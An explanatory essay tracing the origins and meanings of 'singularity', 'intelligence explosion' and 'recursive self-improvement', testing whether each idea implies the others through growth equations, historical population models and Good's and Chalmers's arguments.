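# Singularity, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement: how the three ideas are connected

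## What do the three terms mean, and where did they come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves its own or its successors' ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is growth in machine intelligence that speeds up because each gain helps produce the next. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee. In the usual account, RSI causes an intelligence explosion, which leads to a singularity. An artificial intelligence (AI) would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, and soon the people who started the process could no longer follow it.

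Different people coined the three terms decades apart, with different worries in mind. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, warns that the meanings overlap and have sometimes changed. Much of the argument about whether such an event will happen, or has already begun, is about which event people mean.

### The words in order of appearance

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, a long memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 about his friend and fellow mathematician. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American who helped found computer science, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the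 word, but Ulam was summarizing the conversation, without a date or quotation marks, so it is unclear which of them chose it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite, so the term suggests wild behaviour more than a curve shooting upwards, though it is unclear how exactly Ulam meant it.

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. The British statistician Irving John Good introduced them in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than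 people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, and his opening sentence claimed that the survival of mankind depended on building one early.

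*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959. It also reports that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In the 1960s, Good added the name "intelligence explosion" and a compact argument for it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected Ulam's word with Good's machine. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his essays, describes a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave a fuller account ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence and listed four ways this might happen: computers that "wake up",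 large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine form one superhuman intellect, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

After that, progress would be much faster because the new minds would be driving it, and Vinge saw no reason why they should not create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He compared the change to the emergence of humans. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded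 and a new reality rules". He also noted that, in Ulam's sentence, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

Recursive self-improvement is the youngest of the three terms, and nobody seems sure who used it first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it and think it plausible that he originated it in 2001. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and the founder of the Singularity Institute, had earlier claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. In that mailing-list message (Yudkowsky, 1999), he described how such an AI would redesign itself to be more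 intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to create new infrastructure rapidly, by which he meant nanotechnology. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed the newer phrase separately from ordinary self-improvement when it defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

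Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, took the singularity to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that people expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did, but information technology grows exponentially and so keeps exceeding their expectations. The Alignment Forum entry illustrates this reasoning with the claim that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before. The standard examples, listed on LessWrong, are Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045.

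### What "singularity" can mean

Yudkowsky had grown tired of hearing people mix these views into what he called "Singularity paste". In a 2007 post for his Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted people who used the word "Singularity" into three schools and split each school's view into a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil is the chief advocate of the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

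Vinge's school is the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong version holds that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue: a person has to play at its level to know where it will move. The example does not establish the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still make a good prediction about who will win.

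Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the school of the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

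Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong ones tend to contradict each other. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon view that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion view that progress would stop following Moore's law as soon as faster minds took over the work.

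People who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend) no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info. The heads of AI companies do use it. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world was now in the singularity, and described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits the idea of accelerating change, but not Vinge's idea of the singularity as an event with a before and an after.

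In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense, as a property of a model in which some quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line and never crosses it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He suggests reading this singularity as physicists often read one in their equations, as a sign that the model must break down somewhere before that point.

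To see which curves do this and which do not, let A be some measure of an AI's capability. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies A by the same factor every year, so the time it takes to double never changes. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling times shrink. One equation covers many such cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and the growth exponent p expresses how strongly the level of A drives its own growth. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential (with p = ½, A grows with the square of time). When p is above 1, the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. With p = 2, for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the next takes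 six months, the one after that three months, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote, since other equations give curves that overtake every exponential but stay finite on every date.

An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no point where growth explodes and no date that stands out. In ordinary speech, though, "exponential" often just means "explosive", and Vinge himself wrote of an exponential runaway. Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore cannot come from the shape of an exponential curve alone. It depends on the level of technology he considers decisive, and a different level would give a different year.

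### How developers make AI systems

Understanding the current definitions of RSI requires some knowledge of how AI is built. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, a program sets these numbers, rather than a person writing them by hand. It gives the network examples or tasks, measures how good the output is, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it, repeating this many times. Training uses computing power, or compute, from specialised chips that do arithmetic, and takes weeks or months for a large model. Developers also use compute for experiments that show which training methods work, and for inference, which means running the finished models.

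Better methods can substitute for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can reach the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. As a simple yardstick, they use the accuracy with which GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, predicted text. The training time needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and some methods help large models more than small ones, so the figure does not apply directly to the newest systems.

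AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that produces new AI systems. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It divides AI R&D into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next.

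The 1999 idea of a seed AI that improves its own source code doesn't fit language models well, because their abilities lie mostly in their trained weights. A language model can most readily improve the process that makes the next model, which is why recent definitions refer to successors.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Plenty of software already changes itself, and most of it is harmless. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) ranked such software on three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which the code changes but does not improve. For example, some computer viruses rewrite themselves to evade detection software.

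The middle level is weak self-improvement. Here performance rises while the underlying method stays much the same. A genetic algorithm, for instance, generates many candidate solutions, scores them against a fixed standard, and breeds new candidates from the best. The easy gains come first and later ones get rarer and smaller. Even a program that works directly on itself can get stuck in this way. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, which its owner applies to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient, the second 3 per cent, and a few passes later there is nothing left to gain. (The percentages are illustrative.)

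Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Each version is better than the last at producing the next, and the process can replace the whole algorithm with a different one several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, so he gave a hypothetical one. To qualify, a machine would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than buy more of the kind it already has. He called the improvement "indirect" when human scientists and AI programs design better AI together, and "direct" when a system makes all the changes itself.

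Yampolskiy adds that a true RSI system, the top level, would in theory escape diminishing returns and make ever more substantial improvements. If that is part of the definition, then a system whose improvements taper off doesn't count as RSI, and RSI leads to an explosion by definition.

Ord avoids this by defining the term as broadly as he can. He includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, cases in which AI does all of it, and everything in between. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system. Progress may explode, rise to some multiple of its old speed, or peter out. RSI has clearly begun under this definition, but that doesn't imply any particular outcome. The drawback is that the term "RSI" is not very informative unless the speaker also says how much of the work humans are doing.

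Favaro and Clark define RSI much more strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI R&D, and had said that this process is known as recursive self-improvement. These different definitions could make it seem that Anthropic had RSI in May but not in June, though both statements can be true without any change in the technology.

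Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, use RSI in their title but don't base their analysis on it. The broad sense, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, covers almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. The narrow sense specifies who does the work but not whether the work speeds up. They therefore ask whether the growth rate of AI would still rise as AI gets better if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute were held fixed. If it would, the acceleration is self-sustaining. This corresponds to a p greater than 1 in the equation above, at least for the time being, since the strength of the feedback can change. Humans may well remain involved, but their number need not keep growing.

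In their scheme, AI R&D is "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, even if slow adoption or regulation keeps the humans employed.

Four imaginary cases show where the definitions part company:

| Case | RSI for Ord? | RSI for Anthropic? | Self-sustaining acceleration for Cunningham and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools make human researchers twice as fast, and there it stops | Yes | No | No |
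| AI designs each successor unaided, but each gain is smaller than the last | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fixed staff works with AI on a fixed stock of chips, and progress keeps speeding up | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI designs each successor unaided on a fixed stock of chips, and progress keeps speeding up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle two rows matter most. Progress could slow down after a laboratory dismisses its last researcher, or keep accelerating while all of them still work there. A statistic such as the share of a company's code that AI writes is relevant to the Anthropic column, but by itself it is weak evidence about the last column.

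The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also changed. Good used it for machines reaching a level of intelligence far above that of humans, and his famous passage gives no timetable. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which ties it to the mathematical singularity. Ord also includes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at any given time. He points out that many recent models of an explosion measure how cheaply AI can do research at a given level of ability, so the supply of labour explodes in them and intelligence need not rise at all.

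Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* requires only rapid and accelerating progress, and classifies explosions by what AI has to improve to drive them. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs both of these and better chip production. Forethought expects the software feedback loop to be automated first. It is also the fastest loop, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. A software explosion could multiply AI capabilities a thousandfold and still fail Cunningham and colleagues' test, if its growth curve did not approach infinity at a finite date.

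## Can one of the three happen without the others?

The three ideas are usually presented as a chain, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adds a fourth link. In its version, the singularity is the end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and RSI is the mechanism that drives the process. RSI depends on self-reference, meaning that a program contains or can obtain a description of itself.

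People who fear RSI usually argue that if AI systems start building better AI systems, an explosion will follow, and then a singularity. People who doubt the danger can argue that there will be no explosion if AI lacks some ingredient of RSI. Zhang and colleagues make a conditional version of this second argument when they suggest that fears of runaway RSI may be overstated if AI can never model itself well enough.

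For any two of the three ideas, A and B, whether A implies B needs a separate test from whether B implies A. A single case of A without B, even an imaginary one, is enough to show that A alone does not imply B. The implication then needs a further premise, which may well be true.

### Self-improvement that fizzles out

Ord's broad definition of RSI allows for gains that fizzle out, but RSI without an explosion is possible under stricter definitions too. Suppose an AI designs each successor with no human help, and each successor does research twice as fast as its parent, but each improvement takes three times as much work to find as the one before. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third 27. Progress slows down even though every generation is better than its parent at making improvements.

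If the two numbers are swapped, so that research gets three times faster while improvements get only twice as hard to find, the waiting times become 12 months, 8 months and a little over 5 months. In both cases, each machine builds a better one. Whether the process speeds up depends on how much faster research gets compared with how much harder improvements become to find, and the definition of RSI doesn't specify either rate.

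Small loops of this kind already exist. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which tried to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It tested different training techniques and used the results of each round to adjust its approach in the next. After four rounds, the model's test scores had risen modestly. This was RSI in the broad sense without an intelligence explosion, though four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued.

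The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the same is true of the AI industry as a whole. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The downward claim, that there can be no explosion without RSI, is easier to defend. An explosion is driven by its own results, so those results must contribute to making later systems, which is RSI in Ord's sense. Heavy investment in chips could also make AI improve very quickly, but the speed would come from the money rather than from earlier AI. If investors spent the money because earlier AI had been so profitable, however, there would be a feedback loop through the investors. The downward claim fails in Anthropic's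 strict sense of RSI, because a fixed staff with ever better AI tools could produce an explosion without ever handing all the work over to AI.

### More workers who are no smarter

The amount of AI labour can explode while the AI's intelligence stays the same, as happens in many recent models. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". For example, a laboratory's chips might run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher. Whenever the copies find a way to halve the computation each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Ten such discoveries would give the laboratory about a million researchers, none cleverer than the original thousand.

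Forecasts of such growth are common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs.

A labour explosion could matter a great deal even if AI never became more intelligent. If the work divided perfectly, a million researchers would do in a day what a thousand do in nearly three years. Ord treats the labour models as something of a lower bound, because at every point the AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper, and the best strategy is presumably a mix of the two.

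The link between the two kinds of explosion depends on that last step, which isn't guaranteed. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks with answers that a program can check. On tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the output, present methods might fall short of human ability even with unlimited computing power. In that case, a measure such as efficiency could reach infinity, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, while people remained better at some kinds of thinking.

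### A singularity without machines

The best-known equation with a finite-time singularity describes human population growth. In November 1960, the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they reasoned that because humans communicate, cooperate and form groups, their numbers could grow faster than exponentially.

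Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the equation. With N for the number of people,

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

where a and k are constants that von Foerster's group chose to fit the data. The best value of k was close to 1. The equation has the same form as the one for AI capability, with a growth exponent p of about 2, so the population reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster did not really expect this to happen, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told its readers.

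When k is 1, the population is inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. According to DeLong (1998), 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950, when about 77 years were left. By this rule, the population would reach 5 billion around 1988, 10 billion around 2007 and 20 billion around 2017.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for such a curve. It combines two older ideas, according to *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013). The first is that more people have more ideas. Everyone can benefit from an idea because it doesn't get used up, so technology should improve at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it has consumed any gain in income, so better technology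 increases the population without making people richer.

In the simplest version, better technology feeds more people, so population N rises in proportion to technology. More people also improve technology faster, so it grows at a percentage rate proportional to N. Population then grows at the same percentage rate, which gives dN/dt = kN².

The historical record fits this surprisingly well. In DeLong's figures, the population of the year 1 took more than a thousand years to double, while the population of 1850 doubled in about a century. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact through which technology could spread, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. His comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the population curve alone, since many processes could produce a single rising curve.

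The trend ended only a few years after the paper. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. The equation required the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993 and 10 per cent in 2016.

The change took longer to appear in the total population. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that the population was still ahead in 1994, although IBTimes UK says it began to fall behind in about 1993. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo*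 (2026). Under the doubling rule, the population would have reached that number by about 2008.

Technology kept improving, but people stopped using the gains to have more children, so the step from technology to population in Kremer's model failed. Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI might revive it. Better technology would bring in more money, which would pay for more AI researchers without anyone having more children.

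So a good model of the world can have a finite-time singularity without including machine intelligence. The singularity in Kremer's model still comes from a feedback loop, so it isn't an example of a singularity without feedback. The case also shows that extrapolation is risky, because a pattern that had held for about two thousand years ended within a few decades when one step of the loop stopped working. That step was human reproduction, so its failure isn't much evidence that an AI loop would stop too.

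### Losing sight of the future without an explosion

The loss of foresight that Vinge described could happen without runaway growth in intelligence. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine far more intelligent than any person, but the machine cannot design anything better than itself. Intelligence would rise once and stop, yet people would be no more able to anticipate the machine's ideas than a chess spectator is to guess Deep Blue's moves.

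A constant speedup might be enough to cause a singularity without an intelligence explosion. Ord considers a case in which AI makes AI progress ten times faster than it would be with humans alone, and the multiplier then stays at ten. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. If the original curve was exponential, the new one would be a steeper exponential, with no explosion. Governments and companies that need several years to respond to a new technology could still lose track completely.

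In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor and computer scientist Jonathan Zittrain notes that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better" for the next one. After a few generations, the systems could be quite different from the earlier ones. Their goals could become hard to foresee even if the change were slow and their capability barely grew.

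People could also still be able to foresee what comes next after an intelligence explosion. Ord lists several limits that might stop an explosion, including limitations of the AI that started it, which could take effect long before any limit on intelligence itself. If an AI went from the ability of a weak student to that of an average engineer in a month and then stopped improving, its growth would have been explosive while it lasted, but people would have no trouble understanding the result.

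### What is the "self"?

The smallest thing that might count as improving itself is a single program that edits its own files. Many AI agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The Gödel Agent rewrites its scaffold but not its model. Zhang and colleagues count this as partial self-modification because, in their view, the "self" should include every part that the improvement depends on. *Recursive self improvement is three different things* describes work on scaffolds as the improvement "of systems, not of minds", but argues that it could still produce dangerous autonomous agents.

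The next candidate is a model that builds a new model. Zittrain compares the two to a parent and child, in a process in which people ask an AI to create a better AI, then ask the child to create its own child. Strictly speaking, no model here improves itself, because the parent stays the same and only the models that come after it are better.

The self in recursive self-improvement can be a whole company, with its staff, chips, data and models, rather than an AI alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, discusses this finding and suggests that human researchers probably do most of the specifying, following objectives set by human managers. If so, the self that improves is the company, which uses its AI to improve its AI,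 and not the AI alone.

The largest candidate is the economy. *Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is an important input to more and better versions of itself, and argues that this is the normal course of technological history. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for more railways. "Strong recursion" means that a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. According to the essay, this has apparently never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

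Whether RSI is new therefore depends partly on how large the self is. Economies have improved themselves since people first made tools, but a model that creates its successor alone would be new. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that programs have refined their own performance for decades, so even the smallest kind of self is not always new. He also argued that real RSI would require a system to improve its training and hardware and to test the results exhaustively in the real world. Such a system would have to include much of an industry.

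Researchers use the words just as loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) object that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" lump together very different ambitions. They sort 1,250 papers by two questions: what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process), and how far humans remain in the loop. These questions are more useful than asking whether a system "really" improves itself, because people can check the answers.

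Whether RSI requires self-reference also depends on what counts as the self. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program needs a description of itself if it is finite and self-contained and can direct changes to every part of itself. A company doesn't meet these conditions. Its engineers can train a better model without a complete description of the old one, and an AI can write the training code for its successor without reading its own weights. Conversely, self-reference alone doesn't produce RSI, since programs called quines print their own code exactly and never improve it.

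In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who disputes that RSI is close, compares a fully closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until there is only noise. Groups of AI agents are usually copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. He argues that a loop therefore needs a source of variety, as well as something to judge the results. He quotes Chen and colleagues' remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

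As evidence, he cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they were bad at noticing that an approach had failed and starting again. This is evidence against a closed loop made only of those agents, but it is less relevant to a loop that also includes people.

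Feedback doesn't require any one part to improve itself, as Salvaggio's own comparison to a microphone and speaker illustrates. Ord uses the same example, with the microphone 30 metres from the speaker. The signal travels along a wire to the speaker and through the air back to the microphone, and the sound gets louder with each trip of about a tenth of a second. Neither the microphone nor the air amplifies itself, and the power comes from outside, but the volume rises because the parts form a circuit. AI progress could likewise speed itself up while passing through a model, a human who chooses the next experiment and a factory that makes the chips.

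But Salvaggio has a point, because the microphone makes the sound louder without making it better. For capability to keep rising, some part of the loop has to tell good changes from bad ones, and keep doing so as the systems change. If people do this, the loop can't run faster than they can judge the changes, and they have a chance to stop it. If AI does it, the outcome depends on how good its judgement is.

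Of the claims that connect the four ideas, only the last two in this table hold even in part:

| Claim | Does it hold? | Premise that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference leads to RSI | No: a quine only copies itself | The program can find changes and recognise the good ones |
| RSI leads to an intelligence explosion | No: the gains can shrink | Research speeds up by more than the rising difficulty slows it down |
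| A labour explosion leads to an intelligence explosion | No: there may be more AI workers, none of them smarter | The extra workers can discover how to make AI smarter |
| An intelligence explosion leads to Vinge's singularity | No: it can stop at a level people understand | Growth continues far beyond human ability |
| An intelligence explosion leads to a finite-time singularity | No: growth can speed up and stay finite on every date | Trips around the loop get shorter fast enough, and the gains add up without limit |
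| Vinge's singularity requires an intelligence explosion | No: one superhuman machine could be enough | There is no other way to lose foresight |
| A finite-time singularity requires an intelligence explosion | No: von Foerster's equation describes people | The quantity that goes to infinity is machine intelligence, and its own growth drives it |
| An intelligence explosion requires RSI | Yes in Ord's sense, no in Anthropic's | For Anthropic's sense: AI does all the work |
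| RSI requires self-reference | Only for some programs | The system is finite and self-contained, and can direct changes to every part of itself |

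## Does Good's argument show that an explosion would follow?

Good's argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine takes two sentences and leaves out several steps. With those steps added, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. (Good's definition)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (stated)
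3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can. (follows from 1 and 2)
4. Humans designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself. (unstated)
5. The better machine can repeat the step, and so can each of its successors. (unstated)
6. The gains do not shrink so fast that they add up to very little. (unstated)
7. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

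Step 2 treats design as purely intellectual work. Chip designers also need factories, and people who train language models may need weeks of computer time to find out whether an idea works. The argument depends more on steps 5 and 6. A machine might be able to improve on itself only once, or it might go on improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

At a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parody of Good's argument that shows how much depends on these steps. Suppose someone trains a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at everything teachers do. That includes training teachers, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers suggests where the parody might fail. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher by ordinary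 methods. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make the gains dwindle. AI design may well differ in all these respects, but showing that requires evidence about AI, which Good's two sentences don't provide.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

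1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in an explosion expect. Each line of the argument also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might realise that creating a successor was not in its interest.

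This condition makes the argument easier to defend but its conclusion less informative. If a worldwide electricity shortage stalled the loop, Chalmers's conclusion could still be true even though no explosion occurred.

Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. John Lucas and Roger Penrose have objected that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do, and John Searle has objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might lack understanding. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could exploit whatever physical processes the brain exploits, and that his argument requires only that machines behave intelligently. A machine that behaved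 superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't one, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be one either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's language models are made with machine learning, so the second premise seems fairly likely to hold if human-level AI is developed the same way.

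The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise requires only a small extension, from the human level to slightly above it. After that, more intelligent systems would presumably find new methods.

The third premise restates Good's argument with its missing steps made explicit. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every machine can create a successor that exceeds its intelligence by at least δ, enough generations will produce AI++. To establish that every machine can do this, Chalmers needs a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

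Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on this thesis. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its parent, on a scale where percentages make sense. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. The machines go on improving forever, but they never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. For the hundredfold increase, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system over those 49 generations.

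### Is there one thing that grows?

All of this seems to assume that intelligence is a single quantity inside a machine. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, rejected this assumption in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is tied to its environment. In his view, a brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, a culture and a set of problems it is suited to, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping.

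Chalmers had responded to an objection similar to Chollet's in 2012, five years before MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017). Some of his commentators had said that AI would lack a body or a culture. He wrote that if these are crucial, engineers can give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This answers the claim that machines cannot have what human intelligence needs, but not the worry about speed, because a culture or a set of real-world experiments may take much longer to improve than a program.

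Chalmers also has a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes that some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also assumes that raising G far enough raises another capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both assumptions hold, G and H will explode unless something prevents it. The link to G needs separate evidence for each H. Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and programming ability could conceivably explode without much improvement in other capacities.

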